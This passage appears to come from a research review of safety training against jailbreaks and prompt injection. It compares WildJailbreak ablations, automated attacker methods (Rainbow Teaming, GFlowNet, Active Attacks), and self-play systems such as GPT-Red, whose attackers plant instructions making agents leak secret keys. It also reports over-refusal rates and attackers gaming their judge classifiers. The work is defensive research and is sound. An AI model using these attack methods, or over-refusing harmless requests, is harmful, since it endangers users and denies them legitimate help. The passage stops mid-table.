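Attacks in the in-domain test succeeded against the DAN-trained model 68.3 percent of the time, barely less than the 71.0 percent for the model trained on the stripped mix. The DAN data therefore gave almost no protection against WildJailbreak's attacks, while WildJailbreak protected better against DAN than DAN's own data did. This is probably the best evidence in these experiments for a broad mix, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because WildJailbreak also supplied plain requests and harmless prompts, and the harmless prompts turn out to matter a great deal.

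### Why harmless lookalikes matter

The next table shows what happened when Jiang and colleagues added only some parts of WildJailbreak to the stripped mix. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Safety data added | In-domain attacks | DAN attacks | Plain harmful requests | Over-refusal on disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 | 59.1 | 0.8 |
| Plain harmful | 58.2 | 49.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
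| Plain harmful and benign | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial harmful | 1.0 | 44.3 | 32.1 | 54.8 |
| Adversarial harmful and benign | 2.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| Both harmful parts | 0.2 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 54.4 |
| All four parts | 1.7 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Training on adversarial harmful prompts alone almost eliminated successful in-domain attacks, but DAN attacks succeeded about as often as after training on plain prompts (44.3 against 43.7 percent). The model also refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. Adding adversarial benign prompts cut over-refusal to 2.8 percent, as intended, and also cut the success rate on DAN to 16.0 percent. With 300 test prompts, sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way near 44 percent, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the 28-point fall. The difference between 16.0 and 14.0 percent is small enough to be chance.

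Jiang and colleagues present the benign prompts as a remedy for over-refusal, and it isn't obvious why examples of helpful answers should make a model harder to jailbreak. The most likely reason is that they keep the model from learning to refuse anything that reads like a WildTeaming rewrite. That rule works perfectly on in-domain attacks, but it fails on harmless rewrites and is of little use against DAN templates, which people wrote in a different style. Once half of the rewrites are harmless, the model has to base its response on the request itself, a skill that can transfer to other kinds of attack. The small rise in in-domain attack success, from 1.0 to 2.5 percent, also fits this explanation, since the model has lost a cue that worked well there.

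Alternatively, the benign examples may have changed how the model answers rather than what it refuses. A model trained on them might respond to a DAN prompt by playing along and writing something innocuous, which the judge would count as a failed attack. Jiang and colleagues also tested the model on JailbreakTrigger, a set of simpler jailbreaks that they scored by refusals. The model refused 80.5 percent of these prompts without the benign examples and 80.0 percent with them, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. But training on plain harmful prompts alone reached 82.5 percent, so the test may be too easy to show a difference. Counting refusals on the DAN test would help decide between the two explanations.

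The number of extra examples does not explain the improvement. In a smaller series of runs, training on 10,000 adversarial prompts, half of them harmless, gave an attack success rate of 26.3 percent on DAN. Training on the harmful prompts alone gave 44.3 percent, although that run apparently used 50,000 of them. With just 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate was already down to 42.0 percent.

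The benefit was specific to disguised harmless prompts. Adding benign prompts to the plain harmful ones reduced the attack success rate on DAN only from 49.3 to 43.7 percent, which could be noise. Testing for over-refusal also requires disguised prompts. The model that refused 54.8 percent of the disguised harmless prompts refused only 7.2 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a standard set of plain questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The original Tulu2Mix model refused 9.6 percent of them, so on XSTest alone the over-refusing model would have looked better.

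Training on disguised prompts doesn't replace training on plain ones. A model trained on only the two adversarial parts of the data still answered 20.8 percent of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.1 percent after training on all four parts.

### From 2,000 to 60,000 safety examples

To see how much data was needed, Jiang and colleagues halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added between 2,000 and 60,000 from WildJailbreak. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of these sizes.

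| Safety examples | In-domain, all four parts | DAN, all four parts | DAN, adversarial parts only | DAN, plain parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| 2,000 | 9.5 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 57.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 26.3 | 53.0 |
| 20,000 | 4.6 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 56.0 |
| 40,000 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 41.7 |
| 60,000 | 2.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 46.3 |

The first 2,000 examples account for about two thirds of the total fall on DAN. Results on DAN show no clear further gain beyond 40,000 examples, although the in-domain rate keeps improving. The main run, with 200,000 safety examples and twice the general data, reached 14.0 percent, about the same as the result from 60,000 examples here. Training on plain prompts helped much less at every size.

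Jiang and colleagues conclude that the scale of safety data matters, which seems right for volumes up to about 40,000 examples. Their curve shows much less about breadth, because every run draws on the same 500 tactic clusters. A run with 2,000 examples from all four parts contains about 500 adversarial harmful prompts. If the number of tactics per prompt is spread evenly from two to seven, these prompts average 4.5 tactics each and contain about 2,250 in total, or 4.5 per cluster. With even sampling, the chance that a given cluster is missing is about e^(−4.5), or 1 percent. Even the smallest run therefore includes nearly every cluster.

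Coverage of tactic pairs grows much more. Under the same assumptions, an average prompt contains 9.3 pairs, and 500 clusters allow 124,750 pairs. The 2,000-example run would cover about 4 percent of them and the 60,000-example run about two thirds. These are rough upper estimates, since the attacker models could ignore tactics. As the training set grows, the number of single tactics hardly changes, while the number of examples, harmful requests and combinations all rise. The improvement on DAN could come from any of these three increases.

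### No run varies the number of tactics

The appendices of *WildTeaming at Scale* vary the amount of data, which parts of WildJailbreak are included, and the choice of safety dataset. No run in the main text or appendices varies the number of tactics while holding the number of examples fixed.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that WildJailbreak's "diversity and comprehensive coverage" enable a more systematic defence than earlier data. The support for this is that WildJailbreak beat the public datasets, but those differ from it in many other ways. Jiang and colleagues themselves propose one that has nothing to do with diversity. HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF contain pairs of answers ranked by preference, and the better answer in a pair may still be a poor one to imitate. Their results show that this particular dataset works well, and that disguised lookalikes are a large part of the reason.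 They leave open whether 500 clusters protect better than 50 would have. (Experiments that do separate breadth from volume come later.)

### Later models trained on WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak soon became standard in open training mixes. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, combined it with other safety data to train a family of open models. Removing all the safety data from the fine-tuning mix of the 8B model reduced its average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, with little effect on most other skills. They did not remove WildJailbreak separately, so its share of the benefit is unknown. They held back unseen tests for other skills but, as they acknowledge, not for safety. They removed training prompts that overlapped with their safety tests, about 0.7 percent of WildJailbreak, but this catches only near-copies.

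A good score on WildJailbreak's own test can also mean different things depending on the training data. A model trained on the full dataset is tested on familiar tactics. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* uses only the plain prompts as starting points for training and keeps the adversarial ones for evaluation, which makes the same test harder.

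Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful later evidence in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*. They fine-tuned two newer models on WildJailbreak, then attacked them with methods from other sources. The models' developers had already post-trained both. The table shows attack success rates in percent, converted from the reported defence rates, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
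|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 86.3 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepInception | 47.6 | 1.6 | 62.9 | 4.8 |
| PAP | 35.1 | 24.0 | 61.3 | 31.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 33.9 | 32.3 | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| TAP | 57.5 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 59.4 |
| PAIR | 73.8 | 67.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |

The results are very uneven. Training on WildJailbreak nearly eliminated successful attacks from GPTFuzzer, which varies human-written jailbreak templates, and DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction. Both resemble what ordinary users write in chat logs. PAIR and TAP, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the target's answers, still succeeded most of the time against Qwen, as did PAIR against Llama. GPTFuzzer also adapts to its target, so adaptation alone can't explain the difference. It seems more likely that WildJailbreak helps most against attacks that resemble its contents, even if they come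 from a different source.

The choice of judge considerably affects some of these figures. With HarmBench's classifier instead of Llama Guard, PAIR's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B falls from 42 to 31 percent, and ReNeLLM's falls from 24 to 12 percent. The protection against ReNeLLM is then substantial, although it looks negligible in the table.

Cao and colleagues also changed how the model learns to respond to attacks. In their "Answer-Then-Check" format, the model summarises the answer it would give, then checks the summary against safety policies before answering or refusing. The idea is that harmful intent is easier to spot in a draft answer than in a disguised question. A Llama model trained this way on about 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts resisted several attacks better than one trained with ordinary answers on the full 262,000, so changing the target response helped more than quadrupling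 the data.

Cao and colleagues then added about 17,000 prompts made with PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer. The resulting model was more resistant to TAP and ReNeLLM, neither of which was in the mix, and they credit the wider variety of jailbreaks. The larger mix also had 27 percent more examples, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement, since as few as 500 examples worked nearly as well as the full set on a smaller group of tests. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that TAP works much like PAIR, so the improvement on TAP may come from training on PAIR prompts, which makes ReNeLLM the better test of whether the added variety helped.

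## Searching automatically for many different attacks

WildTeaming can only recombine tactics that people have already used. A developer can instead let an attacker model find attacks by trial and error. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model answers, a classifier scores how harmful the answer is, and the attacker learns to write prompts that score higher. This search can find thousands of working attacks in a couple of days, but the attacker tends to find one that works and repeat it, which researchers call mode collapse.

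### Why an attacker rewarded only for success repeats itself

Suppose only two kinds of attack work on a target, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. An attacker that uses the first kind with probability p earns 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) on average, which is 0.8 + 0.1p. This is highest when p is 1, so training the attacker to maximize average reward removes the second kind, even though its reward is nearly as high. A developer who trains on the attacker's output then gets many examples of the first kind and none of the second.

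Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) reported an extreme case of this in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to attack Google's Gemma-2b-it using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. About 98 percent of the attacker's prompts succeeded, but they were almost identical. When the researchers tried the prompts on ten other models, the prompts worked on one and failed completely on the other nine.

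The usual fix is a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones, but it's hard to choose its size. When Lee and colleagues added one to PPO, a more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithm, the attacker found nothing that worked on Gemma-2b-it. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, tried PPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small model. Without a bonus, 92 percent of 1,024 prompts succeeded, but they contained only about three distinct attacks. Adding a bonus cut the success rate to 37 percent and raised the number of distinct attacks only to about four.

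Another option is to change the attacker's goal so that it uses each kind of attack in proportion to its reward. The shares in the example are then 0.9/1.7 and 0.8/1.7, or 53 and 47 percent.

### A grid with one cell for each kind of attack

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, keep attacks varied without training an attacker. They set up a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that category and style.

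Each step of the search tries to improve one cell:

1. The system picks a prompt from anywhere in the grid and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model (Llama 2 70B) rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style.
3. The system discards the result if its wording is too close to the original prompt. This removes about 24 percent of rewrites.
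4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt.
5. The prompt that produced the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

Prompts compete only within a cell, so a very successful role-play prompt can't push out a weaker one that uses misspelling. It can still be rewritten to produce prompts for other cells. The search did worse without this reuse, both when the researchers wrote each new prompt from scratch and when they allowed rewriting only within a cell.

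After 2,000 steps, about 92 percent of the prompts in the grid worked on Llama 2-chat 7B, according to GPT-4. Without the check for similar wording, the rate was 99 percent, but the prompts became much more alike. Mode collapse can happen even in a grid because the styles overlap, so one strong prompt with small changes can fill several cells.

Samvelyan and colleagues used the method to build a small attack mix. They filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B. They fine-tuned the model on the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the grids, paired with refusals, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, or from 95 to 0.7 percent with Llama Guard as the judge. The success rate of PAIR, which was not in the mix, fell from 14 percent to zero on a standard list of 100 harmful requests. The PAIR result is encouraging but limited evidence,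 because PAIR had found only 14 working prompts before the fine-tuning, covering 11 of the requests.

The 300 test prompts came from the same grid as the training prompts, so only their wording was new. When the researchers ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, 39 percent of the resulting prompts worked. The second search used the same ten styles, so the model had mostly learned to resist the prompts that the first search tended to produce, rather than the styles themselves.

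A fixed grid also limits the search to attack styles that the researchers chose in advance. Within those styles, the search finds better wordings and shows which styles work for which topics. Combinations of styles have no cells of their own. A rewritten prompt may keep traces of its parent's style, but the search does not record them. Ten styles form 45 pairs, so covering the pairs in all ten risk categories would take another 450 cells. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are fixed and that the size of the grid limits the number of prompts.

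### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Lee and colleagues wanted variety without a list of categories. They used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model trained to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward. For a prompt x, the training loss is

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, R(x) is the reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, which is 1.7 in the example with two attacks. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then p(x) = R(x)/Z. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the attacker learns an estimate of Z during training.

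The reward combines harmfulness with fluency to stop the attacker from writing gibberish that confuses the classifier. It is roughly the harmfulness score to the power 1/β, times the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the score is raised to the tenth power. If the two kinds of attack are equally fluent, this changes the split from 53 and 47 percent to about 76 and 24 percent. A third kind with a score of 0.4 would appear only once for every 3,300 uses of the highest-scoring kind. So in practice even a GFlowNet mostly writes the attacks that are easiest to find.

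Fluency can matter even more. Lee and colleagues give example prompts with nearly equal harmfulness scores but log-probabilities of −26 and −83. By this formula, the attacker should generate the first nearly 10²⁵ times as often as the second.

To correct this, the researchers added a second stage. They collected the prompts that the attacker generated during training, kept those that passed thresholds for harmfulness and fluency, and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them. All the prompts count equally at this stage, so rare attacks that the search has found are no longer at a disadvantage. The second stage took about two hours, compared with 42 for the first, and raised the success rate on Gemma-2b-it from 12 to 85 percent.

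Reinforcement learning and GFlowNets differ more in practice than in theory. Most reinforcement-learning attackers are also penalized for straying from ordinary text, and in theory the best attacker under that penalty has the same spread-out form as a GFlowNet's target. But a GFlowNet can keep learning from stored prompts, including ones it would now rarely write, while PPO learns only from what it is currently writing, so once it stops using an attack, it no longer trains on it.

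For the defence experiment, Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of six attack methods and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse each set. The copy trained on the GFlowNet prompts was the most robust to attacks from the reinforcement-learning methods, and none of the other copies could resist the GFlowNet prompts. All six sets were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. However, the reinforcement-learning baselines were very weak. REINFORCE produced nearly the same prompt 1,024 times, and PPO with a novelty bonus produced prompts that didn't work on the original model. The experiment therefore shows only that varied attacks make better training data than near-copies of a single attack.

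### Making old attacks stop paying

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues found in *Active Attacks* (2025) that GFlowNet attackers still settle on easy attacks. In their examples from one target, the GFlowNet kept generating prompts that asked how to find out where somebody lives. To counter this, they fine-tune the target after every 1,000 training steps to refuse all the successful prompts collected so far. They also reset the attacker to its starting point and empty its store of prompts so that it doesn't keep repeating the old attacks.

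In the example with two attacks, fine-tuning might reduce the value of the first kind from 0.9 to 0.05. The second kind, at 0.8, is then the best available, so even an attacker that only maximises reward will switch to it. This would explain why the method also improved REINFORCE and PPO. The method added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a training run of about 22.5 hours.

Yun and colleagues use the hardened copies of the target only to steer the search. They train the final attacker on the combined prompts from all rounds, and the final defence on 1,024 of that attacker's prompts. In *GPT-Red*, by contrast, the defender that learns alongside the attacker is the model the developer wants to harden.

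### Comparing pairs of attacks

Kwon and colleagues blame part of the GFlowNet's mode collapse on Z. If the attacker's estimate of Z is too low, for example, training pushes up the probability of whatever the attacker happens to write, good or bad. Their Stable-GFlowNet removes Z by comparing two prompts, a and b, at a time:

(log [p(a)/p(b)] − log [R(a)/R(b)])²

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels out. In the example, the loss is zero when the attacker uses the first kind of attack 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as often as the second, which gives the same 53 and 47 percent as before. Kwon and colleagues prove that the two losses have the same best solution, so any benefit must come from easier training.

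Harmfulness scores are noisy because the target can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the method also ignores pairs of prompts whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, usually 0.5. For example, it would skip comparing a reward of 0.9 with one of 0.8, because their logs differ by only 0.12. Skipping these pairs doesn't change the best solution as long as chains of other comparisons connect all the prompts.

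Stable-GFlowNet also changes the fluency term. Instead of multiplying the reward by the prompt's probability, it sets the reward to zero if the prompt's seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. Prompts that pass this test keep their full reward, so unusual but readable attacks are no longer penalized.

The new fluency term seems to matter most. The original GFlowNet loss found 14 distinct successful attacks with the old fluency term and 67 with the new one. Comparing pairs raised this to 108, and ignoring small differences raised it to 121. With the old fluency term, comparing pairs found only 20. Kwon and colleagues also tried replacing Z with a simple average or median over each batch, which gave 106 and 110 distinct attacks, so comparing pairs has no special advantage by itself. The difference between 110 and 121 may also be noise, since the full method's count varied by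 about 13 between runs.

### The cross-attack test

A cross-attack test compares two methods by training one copy of a model to resist each method's attacks, then attacking each copy with the other method's prompts. If method A's attacks succeed against the copy trained on method B's, but B's attacks fail against the copy trained on A's, then A's attacks probably cover most of what B's do, and more.

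Yun and colleagues ran this test on four small models, with 1,024 training prompts from each method. The table shows average attack success rates in percent, converted from their defence rates.

| Target trained on | REINFORCE attacks | PPO + novelty attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 92.2 | 81.5 | 96.6 | 88.8 |
| REINFORCE | 0.0 | 17.0 | 37.2 | 55.0 |
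| PPO + novelty | 13.4 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
| GFlowNet | 6.6 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 28.1 |
| Active Attacks | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every defence blocks nearly all the attacks from its own method. About 28 percent of the Active Attacks prompts get past the GFlowNet defence, while GFlowNet prompts almost never get past the Active Attacks defence. Yun and colleagues highlight a gain of more than 400 times, from 0.07 to 31.28 percent. Those figures are for the Qwen model alone, and 0.07 percent is about two of the 3,072 prompts across three runs, so the ratio means very little. The 28 percent is also an average over runs that varied widely. On Gemma, the rate was 26 percent with a standard deviation of 37 points.

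Part of the asymmetry comes from the design. The first round of Active Attacks is ordinary GFlowNet training against the original target, so its attack mix includes the attacks that GFlowNet training tends to find. The 0.2 percent success rate is therefore close to a test on known attacks. The 28 percent rate is more informative about unfamiliar ones, and it suggests that the GFlowNet defence gave some protection against them, because the same prompts succeeded 89 percent of the time before training.

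The REINFORCE row is more surprising, because that defence trained mostly on repetitions of a few prompts yet cut the success of PPO attacks from 82 to 17 percent and of Active Attacks prompts from 89 to 55 percent. Some of this may be due to overlap, since both REINFORCE and PPO converged on questions about breaking into computer networks in the published examples. The model may also have become more likely to refuse in general.

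Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They included Jailbreak-R1, an existing attacker model, without retraining it for this target. The figures are again success rates in percent.

| Target trained on | GFlowNet attacks | Rainbow Teaming attacks | Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 93.8 | 66.1 or 3.7 | 92.6 |
| GFlowNet | 4.7 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.9 | 0.5 | 56.3 |
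| Rainbow Teaming | 64.1 | 1.8 | 83.2 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Stable-GFlowNet and the ordinary GFlowNet show the same pattern as in the first table. The Rainbow Teaming results are hard to use. Kwon and colleagues report a success rate of 66.1 percent on the original target, but elsewhere they count 38 successes in 1,024 prompts, which is 3.7 percent. The lower figure fits better with their remark that the method rarely succeeds. They also duplicated the attacks from weak methods until each had about 900, so the Rainbow Teaming defence may have trained on the same 38 prompts about 24 times each. If so, its results are a poor test of what a well-filled grid can do.

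The number of distinct attacks didn't predict which defence worked better in this comparison. Jailbreak-R1 produced about 75 distinct successful attacks and the GFlowNet about 18, but the GFlowNet defence let through 22.5 percent of Stable-GFlowNet attacks, compared with 56.3 percent for the Jailbreak-R1 defence. The two GFlowNet methods started from the same kind of attacker model and trained against the same target, so their attacks probably resemble each other. Training on a few attacks similar to those used in the test may protect better than training on many dissimilar ones. Kwon and colleagues did not include Active Attacks, so it's unclear which of the two newer methods gives the better defence.

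Both teams tested the hardened models on prompts written for the original ones. A new search against the hardened models would probably find more successful attacks. With Rainbow Teaming, the success rate was 0.3 percent on held-out prompts but 39 percent after a new search. In Active Attacks, each round is useful only if a new attacker can still find prompts that work on the hardened target.

### Whether these prompts are jailbreaks

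Of the four methods, only Rainbow Teaming searches for jailbreaks, meaning disguised requests. The GFlowNet methods mostly produce plain questions and instructions. Yun and colleagues limit prompts to 20 tokens and the target's answers to 30, which leaves little room for an elaborate disguise or a detailed harmful answer. Lee and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. The attacks in these experiments therefore vary mainly in topic and phrasing, and the results don't show that a model trained this way would resist an unfamiliar tactic.

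The prompts are also not always harmful. Untrained targets blocked about 98 percent of the prompts that Yun and colleagues generated by imitating standard collections of harmful requests. A search for plain prompts that still succeed will therefore favour borderline prompts and harmless ones that the classifier mislabels as harmful. The published successes of Active Attacks include questions about the standard treatment for tetanus and how to keep other people off one's own network. The classifier labels both as harmful because the answers give specialised advice.

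This matters more when the same classifier rewards the attacker and scores the final test, as in all three GFlowNet papers. The attacker can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes and the defence can learn to refuse those prompts, so the measured success rate falls without the model becoming any safer. Lee and colleagues saw an attacker exploit such mistakes when they rewarded it with an older hate-speech classifier. It produced prompts that scored 0.9 or more even though the target had refused them, while Llama Guard scored the same exchanges at about 0.01. Kwon and colleagues checked their attacks with a second classifier, ShieldGemma, and the success rate of Stable-GFlowNet hardly changed (93.6 against 92.6 percent). They report this check only for attacks on the original target, not on the hardened models. The Rainbow Teaming results are the most independent, because a separate model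 judged the prompts during the search and Llama Guard only influenced which cells to work on. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 81 percent of a sample of 100 answers, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

None of the four papers measures over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. Lee and colleagues and Yun and colleagues tested general ability on six standard tasks, and Kwon and colleagues used one multiple-choice exam. Samvelyan and colleagues added a helpfulness score, which fell from 0.518 to 0.513. A model can do well on all of these measures and still refuse any short question about medicine or network security.

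The hardened models trained only on refusals, with no harmless examples in the mix, so they may also refuse harmless requests. When Jiang and colleagues trained on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts without its disguised harmless ones, the result was heavy over-refusal, even with plenty of ordinary examples in the mix. Blanket refusal can't fully explain the defences' scores, since the GFlowNet defence still answered 28 percent of the Active Attacks prompts. But a more varied set of refused prompts resembles more kinds of harmless question, so the near-perfect scores of the Active Attacks and Stable-GFlowNet defences may partly reflect over-refusal.

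## Training attacker and defender against each other

Active Attacks hardens its target in stages to make the attacker move on to new attacks. In self-play, the attacker and defender train together throughout, so the attack mix keeps changing as the defender improves. The largest published example is OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, which used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent production models. It focuses mainly on prompt injection but includes some training on jailbreaks.

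### One training round

Each round of GPT-Red's training has seven steps:

1. The system picks an environment, which consists of a conversation and a set of files, and one of several defender models.
2. It picks an insertion point, usually the result of a tool call such as a web search. It also gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees what the defender did, revises the attack and eventually submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
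4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid, for example that it changes only the part of the material that a real attacker could control. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue from there.
6. The attacker earns reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

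The trial runs make the attacker much more effective. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack step by step worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

The attacker's and defender's rewards usually aren't exact opposites, because the defender is also rewarded for completing its task. A defender that ignored every web page would resist every injection hidden in one, but it would fail tasks that depend on those pages. The task reward therefore discourages this defence, which is much like over-refusal.

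For jailbreaks, the attacker tries to steer a conversation towards a harmful answer, and the score depends on how close that answer is to the most harmful one possible. The system rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation. It also rejects attacks that don't look like plausible conversations, which may exclude some odd but effective tactics.

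### How the attacks change during training

OpenAI studied the process in smaller runs, where the attacker tried to make the defender break its developer's instructions. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the defender learned to resist one kind of attack and the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker used simple attacks that claim to override earlier instructions. Later, it used more elaborate attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistakes planted instructions for its own thoughts.

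The researchers also trained defenders against attackers that did not learn, with and without trial runs. Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the best final robustness on held-out tests. This is good evidence that a learning attacker helps. However, such an attacker produces both stronger and more varied attacks, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### Why one defender may not be enough

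In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. This can happen even when the defender is learning. In the earlier example of two kinds of attack, the attacker switches once the defender resists the first kind, so the mix varies over time but is almost all one kind at any moment. If the defender learns slowly, the attacker may never switch. If the defender forgets how to resist the first kind while training on the second, the attacker can go back to the first.

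OpenAI found that training against many defenders countered the collapse, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack. Suppose there are three defenders with these attack success rates:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of attack | 90% | 90% | 5% | 62% |
| Second kind of attack | 30% | 30% | 80% | 47% |

An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart does best by always using the first kind of attack. One that can probe them will use the second kind on defender 3 and succeed 87 percent of the time on average. In this example, several defenders produce varied attacks only because the attacker can find out which defender it faces, as it can through the trial runs in GPT-Red.

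To demonstrate the effect, OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

That is only indirect evidence of breadth. A crude version of a tactic may beat a weak defender but fail against a strong one, while a more refined version of the same tactic beats the strong one. Two defenders that each resisted the attacks that beat the other would be stronger evidence, although those attacks could still differ only in wording. OpenAI gives no count of distinct tactics, and it judged the diversity of the finished GPT-Red's attacks by inspecting them.

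### Results for GPT-5.6

GPT-Red trained against defenders up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement, the company used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. It had already trained earlier production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The attack mix for production models therefore adapts at least from one release to the next, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much it adapted to GPT-5.6 during that model's training.

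The main tests of indirect prompt injection, where the attack is in material that the model reads while working, were these:

| Test | What is new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red attacks, after training on the weaker half | Harder attacks from the same attacker | Defender success from just over 50 to 89 percent across the first three tests |
| One held-out dataset from each area, such as web search | The tasks and scenarios | As above |
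| Coding agents, an area held out entirely | The area of use | As above |
| GPT-Red attacking GPT-5.6 in a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection competition | The scenarios, and attacks adapted to the finished model | Attack success below 4 percent |
| Human-written attacks from the same competition | The people who wrote the attacks | No successes, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

The defender still failed just under half the time on the hardest of the first three tests, but these attacks were unusually strong because OpenAI had selected ones that worked well before. The tests cover new scenarios more clearly than new tactics. OpenAI says the held-out material includes whole classes of attack, but it doesn't report which tactics the weaker and stronger halves contain. If both halves use the same tactics, the first test mainly measures resistance to better wording.

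The competition result is more impressive because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to the finished model. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red tends to miss.

The 4 percent figure is also an average over attempts. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 4 percent of the time, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 56 percent of the time. The 4 percent figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the announcement's figures for the older GPT-5.1, where GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of scenarios and human attackers found one in 13 percent. The human-written attacks are the most independent of the five tests, but the attackers couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

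GPT-5.6 also did well on direct prompt injections, where the user's message tries to override the developer. It resisted 95.9 percent of the attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models. The announcement reports that Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports that capabilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures for this or for over-refusal.

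All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own model, and the tests stop at GPT-5.6. The improvement over earlier versions could come from more varied attacks, stronger attacks, more training compute or other changes to the model. No experiment held compute fixed while varying the diversity of the attacks.

The GPT-Red paper also does not report how well GPT-5.6 resists refusal jailbreaks. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on these than on prompt injection. Evidence on whether self-play protects broadly against jailbreaks therefore has to come from other experiments, all on much smaller models.

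### Self-play on jailbreaks

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* gives a theoretical reason to expect broad protection. A reward model scores each answer between −1 and 1, and the attacker tries to lower the score while the defender tries to raise it. A plain refusal scores 0, so the defender can always get at least 0 by refusing. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, then no prompt can produce an answer scoring below 0, because the attacker would switch to that prompt. Every answer must therefore be safe, at least according to the reward model.

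This proof assumes an attacker that can switch to any prompt that works. An attacker in mode collapse may never find most of these prompts, so training can stabilize while the defender remains vulnerable to attacks it never faced.

In the practical version, called Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and it also earns reward when the defender refuses a harmless one. An attacker trained against a fixed defender converged on a few patterns, such as requests about disinformation campaigns. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8 percent more diverse than that attacker's, measured with text embeddings.

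In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two separate models in turn. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates several attacks for the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They compared their defenders with published results for Self-RedTeam and for AdvGame, a method that trains both models on pairs of better and worse outputs. All the defenders started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

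| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
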